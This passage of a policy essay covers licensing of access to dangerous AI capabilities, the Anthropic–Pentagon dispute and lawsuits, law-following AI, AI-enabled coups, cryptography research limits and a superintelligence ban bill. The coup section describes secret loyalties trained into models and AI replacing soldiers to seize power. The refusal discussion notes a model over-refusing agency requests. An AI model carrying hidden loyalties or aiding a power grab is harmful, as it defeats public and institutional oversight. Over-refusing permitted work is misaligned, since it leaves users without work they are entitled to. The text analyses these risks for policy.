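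A project licence would deal with the vaccine itself. The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, published in July 2026, suggests how this could work. It bars federal money for some of the most dangerous biology. Butler Snow's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the policy focuses on the risks of the research rather than mainly on a list of pathogens. According to training material from the CITI Program, a lead scientist must assess whether the work counts as dangerous and attest to the answer in writing before applying for federal money. In borderline cases, the scientist and the institution must weigh the risks and benefits before submitting the proposal.

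Reviewers of the sheep vaccine would ask why the laboratory needs these changes and what it will do if one of them makes the virus more dangerous. But research plans change. In 2024, pathogen regulators approved 960 amendments to registrations, of which 677, or about three for every registered organisation, added or modified a description of the work. If the laboratory had to amend its licence each time its questions to the AI took a new direction, it might stop using the AI.

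Licensing each transaction would be much worse for the laboratory. Pathogen officials approved 231 transfers in all of 2024, and five scientists could easily send an AI that many messages in a week. Requiring separate permission makes more sense for a rare event, such as obtaining the altered virus, than for each question in a conversation.

The laboratory would probably do best with a project licence, held by the university, that names the five scientists. It should cover ordinary changes of direction but require separate permission for a few dangerous steps. OpenAI's biology terms are already fairly close to this, since they tie access to an approved use and an institution. A laboratory of five has no misconduct hotline or insider-threat officer, so it would have to rely on the university's.

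Last summer, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered academics 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions but kept biologists and chemists on the company's weaker Opus models. Anthropic was building an access programme with the US government and had enrolled only the first participants.

### Company vetting or a public licence?

The company might refuse the sheep vaccine project, or approve it and later withdraw access. Anthropic lets rejected cybersecurity applicants reapply after seven days, but it reserves "sole discretion" to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI reserves a similar right and need not give a refund. The DEA must normally give reasons and offer a hearing before it revokes a registration, though in an emergency it can suspend the registration first. The holder can then challenge a revocation in a federal appeals court.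 These protections are a major advantage of public licensing for someone whose work depends on access, even if appeals are slow and seldom succeed.

Private contracts also put much of the legal risk on the customer. Under OpenAI's biology and cybersecurity terms, most customers must cover claims by third parties if someone uses their credentials in breach of the terms. The usual limits on liability don't apply to the cybersecurity terms, so a small testing firm could owe more than it is worth. Government bodies that cannot legally accept such a clause are exempt, which may help some state universities. A public scheme could require insurance instead, or protect an AI company that had checked a customer's licence properly. It could also make unlicensed use a crime, whereas a company can only close the account and sue.

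Whether the gatekeeper is a company or a government, it may have favourites. A company could admit its investors and largest customers first, or keep a rival security firm waiting. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for security products that let customers prompt the model, which may be prudent but also limits competition with its own products. Officials have favourites too, and several members of Congress already objected to policy by private letter in June. Publishing the criteria and giving written reasons for decisions would help in both cases. Anthropic's criteria for testing firms are commendably specific.

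One company's approval doesn't carry over to another, so an honest laboratory has to prove itself to each provider, and a dishonest one that is refused can try the next. A single public licence could cover every hosted model, but a laboratory mistakenly refused one would be excluded from them all. Nor would a licence stop someone from running an open-weight model at home. In the United States, a compulsory licence to ask questions might also be challenged as a prior restraint on speech.

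One compromise would be to follow the drug system, in which the DEA relies on state boards to decide who is fit to practise medicine. A government could set the standards and hear appeals while universities and professional bodies did most of the checking. AI companies would then have less power over their customers, and officials would not have to judge every vaccine project themselves.

### Who would lose out

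Licensing tends to favour organisations that already have lawyers, certificates and a reputation. The early members of OpenAI's expanded cybersecurity programme included Bank of America, BlackRock, Citi and Cisco, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. These companies have a lot to protect, but they could also afford other help.

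The companies have tried to include smaller users. Anthropic accepts testing firms without formal accreditation if they have been in business for a year, employ two certified testers and can show recent work. It has also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments* reports that OpenAI covers access costs for selected biodefence developers. These measures don't fully answer the objection, because the companies choose whom to help. The pathogen rules are more reassuring, since Dias and colleagues found that research did not become concentrated around a few gatekeeper institutions.

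Defenders in poorer countries have a stronger complaint. Some of the evidence Anthropic accepts comes from British and American government schemes, which a firm in Nairobi has little reason to join. American officials also help review the top tier. The firm could use an international security certificate or the route for small companies, but it would still have to pay for the certificates. AI companies could reduce this burden by recognising licences from local regulators and paying for checks where none exist.

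A licence can also be stolen, or go to someone who misuses it. Some of the doctors who ran "pill mills" during the opioid epidemic had genuine DEA registrations. To guard against account theft, Anthropic requires phishing-resistant sign-in for its higher tiers and, from 15 December 2026, for Defense Access. This doesn't stop an approved user from copying an answer and selling it. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, an application form for cybersecurity work, says its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". To look for misuse by approved users, Anthropic requires most members to let it keep their data, so a security team usually has to give up some confidentiality to get a licence.

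## What limits bind a government that gives an AI orders?

A government that misuses an AI is much harder to stop than a security tester who misuses her special access to a model. The AI company can close the tester's account, and the police can arrest her. But a government makes many of the rules that apply to it, can keep its requests secret, and can punish a company for refusing them. In 2026 the American government penalised Anthropic after such a refusal, and two courts reached opposite results when the company sued.

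### The rules on paper

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is its own policy, which it can change. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and attack targets on their own once switched on. These weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

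The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve most of them before development starts, and senior officials must approve them again before troops receive them. Some defensive weapons don't need this extra approval, such as a supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that "appropriate" has never had a clear definition. The directive's wording is looser than the description given by a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, who said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". A commander could exercise judgement by choosing the area, time and type of target before launch, then leave the weapon to pick out individual trucks.

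The directive also leaves out cyber operations, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. An AI that reads intelligence reports and suggests targets may therefore fall outside it, even if an officer approves whatever it suggests. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system.

A second, broader set of American rules came in October 2024, in a framework issued with President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25. It barred national security agencies from certain uses of AI, such as tracking people solely for exercising constitutional rights like free speech, or inferring someone's religion from biometric data alone. It also required them to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

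That list is almost certainly no longer in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which rescinds the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the framework is closely tied to the Biden memorandum. The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the replacement gives agencies little information on how to protect people's rights.

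Trump's memorandum forbids agencies from using AI to censor free speech or to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, since such surveillance was already illegal. The memorandum also expressly gives nobody a right to sue over it.

The same memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a yearly review after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could put American troops and allies at risk, and asked what Hegseth would do if the rewrite shortened testing or limited human judgement.

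The EU's AI Act only partly limits European governments, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. The exclusion also covers companies that supply such systems to an army. If the army lends its facial recognition system to the police for a football match, the Act applies, including the police exceptions in Article 5. National constitutions, human rights law and the law of war still apply to the army's own uses, but none was written with AI in mind.

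### Anthropic's two conditions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was fairly permissive. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

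These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitoring software could not block anything.

In autumn 2025, while negotiating a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with an all-lawful-use clause, which lets a government customer use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

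Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company believed AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". It also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

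Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, replied that the Pentagon had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the limits would have restricted the military very little. But officials objected in principle to a supplier setting them. Hegseth told Anthropic at a meeting on 24 February that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department.

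At the end of that meeting, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over essential industries, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

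Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March he formally found that Anthropic posed a supply chain risk. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

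It is not entirely clear how far Anthropic had questioned real operations. Freedberg (2026) reports in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that the company questioned the reported use of Claude in planning combat against Venezuela and Iran. Amodei denied in a statement of 26 February that the company had ever objected to particular military operations.

Trump's June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. National security agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Where the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. Freedberg describes the National Security Agency's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos model as the sort of case the waivers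 are for.

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's new name for itself, describes the terms. The contract permits use of the system for all lawful purposes, but it cites particular surveillance laws and Directive 3000.09, and provides that the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI runs the models on its own cloud service, keeps its safety filters and keeps employees with security clearances involved.

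A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a term that forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government has bought. OpenAI also said agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

On surveillance, the final terms look fairly close to what Anthropic wanted, although the word "intentional" leaves room for argument about data that an agency gathers while pursuing something else. The weapons term is weaker because it depends on a policy that the customer writes. OpenAI responds that the contract applies the laws and policies as they stood when OpenAI signed. This could matter a lot, since Trump ordered a new version of the directive three months later.

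### How much "lawful" permits

Parnell said that mass surveillance is illegal, which is true of some kinds. The Fourth Amendment generally bars American officials from listening to people's calls or searching their homes without a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police also generally need a warrant to get records of someone's past movements from a phone company.

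But many phone apps record where their users go, and brokers sell the records. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it bought such data and did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data that anyone could buy. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the agency was right.

Agencies also hold a great deal of data, and searching it is usually easier to justify legally than collecting it. When they intercept a foreigner's messages, they also get the messages that Americans sent him. They have long been able to search some of these collections for Americans' names, under rules that Congress and the courts have argued over.

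Suppose an agency buys location records for a city and asks an AI to list everyone who attended a protest, work out where they live and predict who will attend the next one. If a human analyst needed an hour for each person, she would need about fifty years to cover 100,000 protesters. An AI could do the work in a day or so and add what the protesters had posted online. It might be lawful for the agency to buy each record and read each post, but the agency would learn far more by combining them than from any single record.

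This project could still be illegal. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but it has an exception for authorised law enforcement activity. Intelligence agencies also have internal rules about Americans' data. An official who wanted the list might argue that he was investigating violence at the protest. Under an all-lawful-use clause, the government's lawyers would normally be the first to decide whether he was right. They might also be the only ones to decide, because the protesters might never learn that the list existed.

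Anthropic's limit would have prohibited mass surveillance of Americans even where it was legal. The company could not have detected a breach, but a Pentagon lawyer asked to approve such a project could have cited a contract term against it.

### Two lawsuits

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March. In April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing while the case continued. Ruling during a war, the judges gave more weight to the military's choice of suppliers than to one company's financial losses. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order.

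| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, with Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting |
| Statute behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Evidence of a risk | Slim, and no sign that Anthropic would sabotage its model | "Ample support" |
| Retaliation for Anthropic's views | Yes | No |
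| Result | Struck down the designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Upheld the designation |

In California, the government's whole case that Anthropic was a supply chain risk was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after the Pentagon installed it. The government later dropped most of this argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust a company that criticised it in the press.

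Judge Lin held that the measures violated the First Amendment because they were retaliation for speech, and that the government violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no chance to respond first. After the designation, the Pentagon kept negotiating and told Anthropic "we are very close here", which would be unusual if it suspected the company of sabotage. Lin rejected one claim, that the government's actions violated the separation of powers.

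The D.C. Circuit's majority took a wider view of what makes a supplier risky. It accepted Hegseth's argument that a heavily restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On this reading, a company can be a supply risk even if the Pentagon doesn't suspect it of wanting to do harm.

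The facts in the California case weaken that argument. Neither a contract clause nor Claude Gov's monitoring software could switch off the model. But a model can refuse requests because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. The danger that concerned the majority is therefore real, but it comes from training and would exist under an all-lawful-use clause too.

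Judge Henderson had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, while Katsas and Rao repeatedly raised the unpredictability of AI models (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

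The request was still pending in mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

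If both rulings stand, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but may not stop those contractors from using Claude for anything else. The cases were about how severely the government may treat a company it has decided not to use. Lin took it as undisputed that the Pentagon may choose its own supplier, and neither court gave suppliers a right to make the government accept their limits. The courts also did not decide whether the government may use AI to analyse purchased data about Americans, how much human judgement an autonomous weapon needs, or what "all lawful uses" covers.

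### What Congress proposed

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which included rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. Most of the rules came from a bill by two senior Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

The draft would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute and require commanders and operators to keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses. These specific requirements would probably bind the Pentagon more than the general phrases, because an inspector can check whether a weapon has a stop button and a log.

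The draft would also ban using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, so an AI could still recommend a target, such as a city, to a president who then gave the order. The Arms Control Association found the draft less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills. The draft would give an important role to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

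On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text it had negotiated with the House. None of the headings in the procurement and research titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) matches the Senate's AI framework. Those titles cover narrower matters, such as autonomy requirements for unmanned ships and a pilot programme on data security for AI. The negotiated text may still include the framework, since rules on military policy and nuclear weapons usually belong in later titles. The June draft is evidence of what the committee wanted, but it is not law.

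A separate bipartisan Senate bill from October would direct the defence secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

### Who could say no?

If the agency in the earlier example goes ahead with its list of protesters, and doing so is clearly illegal, somebody still has to stop it.

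A judge could enforce legal limits on a government's orders to an AI, but only if somebody with a right to sue found out about the orders. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the people suing could not show that the government would intercept their messages. Congress could hold hearings or cut off funding, and an inspector general could investigate, but they also depend on officials or records to learn what happened.

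The AI company is also poorly placed to limit what a government does with its AI. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, and Trump's memorandum forbids agencies from depending on a system that a company can switch off. A company can refuse to sign the next contract, but its refusal matters much less when competitors accept the work, and Hegseth had other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

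In the past, a government that wanted 100,000 dossiers needed hundreds of people to write them, and some of those people might have refused, resigned or called a journalist. American soldiers also have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders. An AI that does the same work without objecting removes this check, even if no law is repealed.

### An AI that obeys the law first

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should be designed to be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. The paper calls an agent that would break the law for its boss an "AI henchman".

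Under this proposal, the developer would train an AI agent to refuse orders that violate core parts of the law, such as criminal and constitutional law. Current models can already read a statute and reason about how it applies, so developers would not need to translate statutes into computer code, as legal scholars once assumed. The law would also impose duties directly on AI agents, much as it does on companies, without necessarily giving the agents any rights.

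If an official asked for the list of protesters, such an agent might first ask what investigation the list was for and who had authorised it. It would refuse if the official admitted that he wanted to frighten people away from the next protest. A human analyst ought to do the same but, unlike the agent, could lose a pension for refusing.

The proposal fits parts of Trump's memorandum well. The memorandum calls for AI systems that operate "in accordance with applicable laws" and that no company can disable. A law-following agent could meet both conditions if the government had approved its training beforehand. But the memorandum also calls for systems that officials can steer towards whatever objectives they set, and an official whose order the agent refused would probably call the agent defective.

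### Coups with fewer people

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider the most extreme illegal order, one to help seize power. Someone who wants to overthrow a democracy, or a president who wants to stay in office after losing an election, needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems could do enough of the work of those soldiers and officials, he would need far fewer people.

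The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, which an army would install without knowing about the loyalty. Or a small group could have sole use of AI much better than anyone else's, and rely on it for strategy, weapons design or hacking.

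Under proposals to prevent AI-assisted coups, developers' rules for their models and governments' contracts would both forbid help with a coup, and military AI systems would have to follow the law. Independent auditors would test models for secret loyalties. No single person could direct a company's or an army's most capable systems without others seeing the requests. Governments would buy from several developers, and other institutions would have access to comparable AI so that they could check what the executive does.

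The Pentagon dispute shows that one of these proposals, buying from several suppliers, has a risk as well as a benefit. Trump's memorandum also tells agencies to do this, and it would help if one company had corrupted its model. But it would also let a leader with bad intentions give each job to the supplier with the fewest scruples. Buying from several companies therefore protects the public only if they all have to meet the same minimum standard. A legislature has to set that standard because the companies are competing for the contract.

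The memorandum's ban on remote shutdowns has a similar problem. It would hinder a rogue employee at an AI company who wanted to disable an army, but also an honest employee who wanted to stop a president from misusing that army.

### Voters, vendors and machines

Supporters of the Pentagon argue that elected officials should decide how to use military technology, because voters can remove them but not Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what will work.

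This is a good argument against letting a company decide during an operation whether the operation may continue. It is much less persuasive against a limit both sides agree on in advance, since the Pentagon can read the contract and buy something else. It also does not work well against law-following AI, because elected legislators wrote the laws the AI would follow, and winning an election does not entitle a president to order a crime.

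However, to train the model, the developer would have to decide what the law means, and a company could present its own preferences as legal requirements. Congress could reduce this danger by naming the laws that an agent must follow and having a body independent of both the company and the agency test it. The tests would have to include orders that the agent should obey, to check that it doesn't refuse too much. Models in the *Blind Refusal* experiments usually refused to help break even unjust rules, and a model that refuses every unfamiliar order as illegal would be of little use to a soldier.

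Unclear law is a harder problem, because many of the most important orders would come with a memo from the government's own lawyers saying they were legal. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers advised that brutal interrogation methods were not torture, and the department withdrew the main opinion two years later. An agent that always accepted such advice would rarely refuse anything a determined president wanted, but one that never accepted it would be overruling the officials whose job is to interpret the law. Officials can also lie about the facts, for example by telling the agent that a judge has issued a warrant.

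A workable version would probably distinguish between clear and doubtful cases. The agent would refuse an order that no competent lawyer could defend, such as an order to falsify election results. In a doubtful case, such as the protest list, it would do the work only after a named official had stated the legal basis in writing and the agent had checked any warrant with the court. It would also keep a record that an inspector general or a congressional committee could read. This would not prevent every abuse, but the official would know that the record identified him.

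The same rule would be too slow in some kinds of combat, because a ship's crew cannot wait for a legal opinion while a missile approaches. The D.C. Circuit worried about this sort of failure. Limits on weapons could be settled during testing, as the Senate draft proposed. Requests about a government's own citizens are rarely so urgent, so stricter checks on them would do less harm.

Even an AI that followed the law perfectly would not have given Anthropic what it asked for. If it is legal to buy and analyse location data, the AI would compile the list. Only Congress can change that, by restricting what data agencies may buy or how they may use it. A statute would also apply to a model that an agency had trained itself or downloaded, which has no supplier to object.

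## Should some tasks be closed to everyone, including AI developers?

Licences and export controls restrict who may do dangerous work. A few proposals would ban it for everyone, including AI developers instructing their own unreleased models. In late 2026 the American government reportedly asked for something close to such a ban in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private.

### Weaknesses in the internet's codes

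When a customer pays an online shop, encryption hides her card number from anyone watching the connection. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody should be able to solve quickly, such as finding the two enormous prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a given number. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods. They said that the weaknesses did not immediately threaten the public or affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics.

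*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had already told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making much faster progress than expected, in private conversations that began in the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to the new standards.

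According to a New York Times report that Faisal (2026) summarises in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA had privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to stop their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but adds that it is unclear whether every company complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work and finish it.

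The NSA disputed these reports on 8 December and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The latter claim would not by itself rule out the request, because a pause in one branch of mathematics need not slow AI in general. In their statement, the companies mention close consultation with the government about disclosure but no pause.

However, the two companies are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards on internal models restrict what the companies' own staff may ask. These restrictions would hinder the tests of code-breaking ability that the companies run on each model before release, so presumably a few approved researchers can still run them.

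VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he approves of how officials handled the encryption problem. If he is right, developers face unpublished limits, and Congress would struggle to find out whether officials apply them evenly.

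### The case against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that anyone who finds a serious weakness should disclose it carefully, so that others have time to respond. But she objects to slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because many skilled attackers have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses.)

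The December findings support her on the second point. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a foreign laboratory could probably find them too. But if the best foreign laboratory is a year behind, its quickest route may be to steal the American work, and a pause would leave less to steal. Outsiders cannot tell whether independent discovery or theft is more likely without knowing what the companies found and how much computing it took.

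Anthropic had published earlier discoveries of this kind. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method of signing documents, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought it was an excellent time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because engineers were already choosing replacements for the old ones. He made an exception for the possibility that AI would solve all the mathematical problems that cryptographers rely on. By December the companies had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use, which gave them a much better reason to withhold the details.

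### Older limits on dangerous knowledge

The NSA had a similar argument with academics in the late 1970s, when university researchers began publishing powerful new methods of encryption. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional engineering society that publishing such work might breach arms export rules. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, later argued publicly that open publication could harm national security.

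In 1981 a study group set up by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which the authors were free to refuse. Some researchers took part, the agency objected to few papers, and the practice eventually lapsed.

This history mostly favours Goldwasser, because the research that worried Inman went on to protect online banking and shopping. But the academics were mainly inventing codes, which the NSA feared foreign governments would use, whereas the worry in 2026 was about breaking codes that nearly everyone already uses.

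George Davida, the study group's only dissenter, had experienced a stricter method. In 1978 he applied for a patent on an encryption device, and the government imposed a secrecy order, which it withdrew after protests. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency can have the Patent Office keep an application secret if disclosure would harm national security. The inventor can claim compensation, but he risks up to two years in prison if he reveals the invention, even if he paid for all the work himself. Orders last a year, but officials can keep renewing them, and thousands are in force. The system depends on inventors applying for patents, and a company that has found a way to break a cipher has little reason to apply.

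The Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 automatically restrict information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel as soon as somebody creates it, unless officials have released it. Lawyers call this information "born secret". The government has applied the rule even to private citizens who used public sources. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

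| Method | What triggers it | What it restricts | Can the research continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review (1981) | An author submits a paper | Publication, if the author agrees | Yes |
| Secrecy order | An inventor applies for a patent and an agency objects | Disclosure of the invention | Yes |
| Born secret rule | Somebody creates the information | Sharing it without authorisation | Yes, but hardly with uncleared colleagues |
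| Reported NSA request (2026) | Officials approach a company | The research itself | Only in a small team coordinating with the NSA |

A born secret rule for cryptography would restrict an AI's discovery before any person had read it. This might appeal to officials who expect AI to make such discoveries faster than anyone can review them. But while not knowing how to build a hydrogen bomb doesn't make ordinary people less safe, a secret weakness in a cipher remains in their bank's computers until somebody replaces the cipher. The companies could withhold the details in December largely because the replacement standards already existed, so banks needed to know only that they should hurry, not how the attack worked.

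### A ban on superintelligence

Some lawmakers want to stop everyone from building AI that surpasses people. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) notes a British bill with the same aim.

Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the American government. The bill would permanently ban such systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could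 face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

The word "match" might cover a system that is no better than a competent office worker at a broad range of tasks. American officials already use the term "superintelligence" loosely. A joint government statement of 2 December, listed by the NSA (2026), refers to "recent advancements in Super Intelligence", apparently meaning current AI.

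The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, which it defines as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and companies could not use such a system internally. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

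Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw existing AI. The sponsors said when they announced the bill that today's models could already hack into computers and automate research. The criminal penalties would also cover reckless violations, so prosecutors would not have to show that a manager intended to build anything forbidden.

This objection looks correct on the wording that Reason quotes. A hospital that ran a capable open-weight model on its own computers could be breaking the law even if its staff only used the model to write letters. The sponsors could reply that their new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so the rest of the model could stay in use. Removing the ability to do AI research would be especially hard, because such research relies on the same programming skill that other customers need.

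Several employees of AI companies support Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, considers an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely result of the present course (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

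The think tank ITIF (2026) argues that a ban would sacrifice medical and scientific advances. Gary Marcus, who has called for an AI agency since 2023, makes a more limited objection in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He opposes a permanent ban imposed by one country alone, but thinks a temporary pause, perhaps even of several years, may be necessary.

### AI that improves AI

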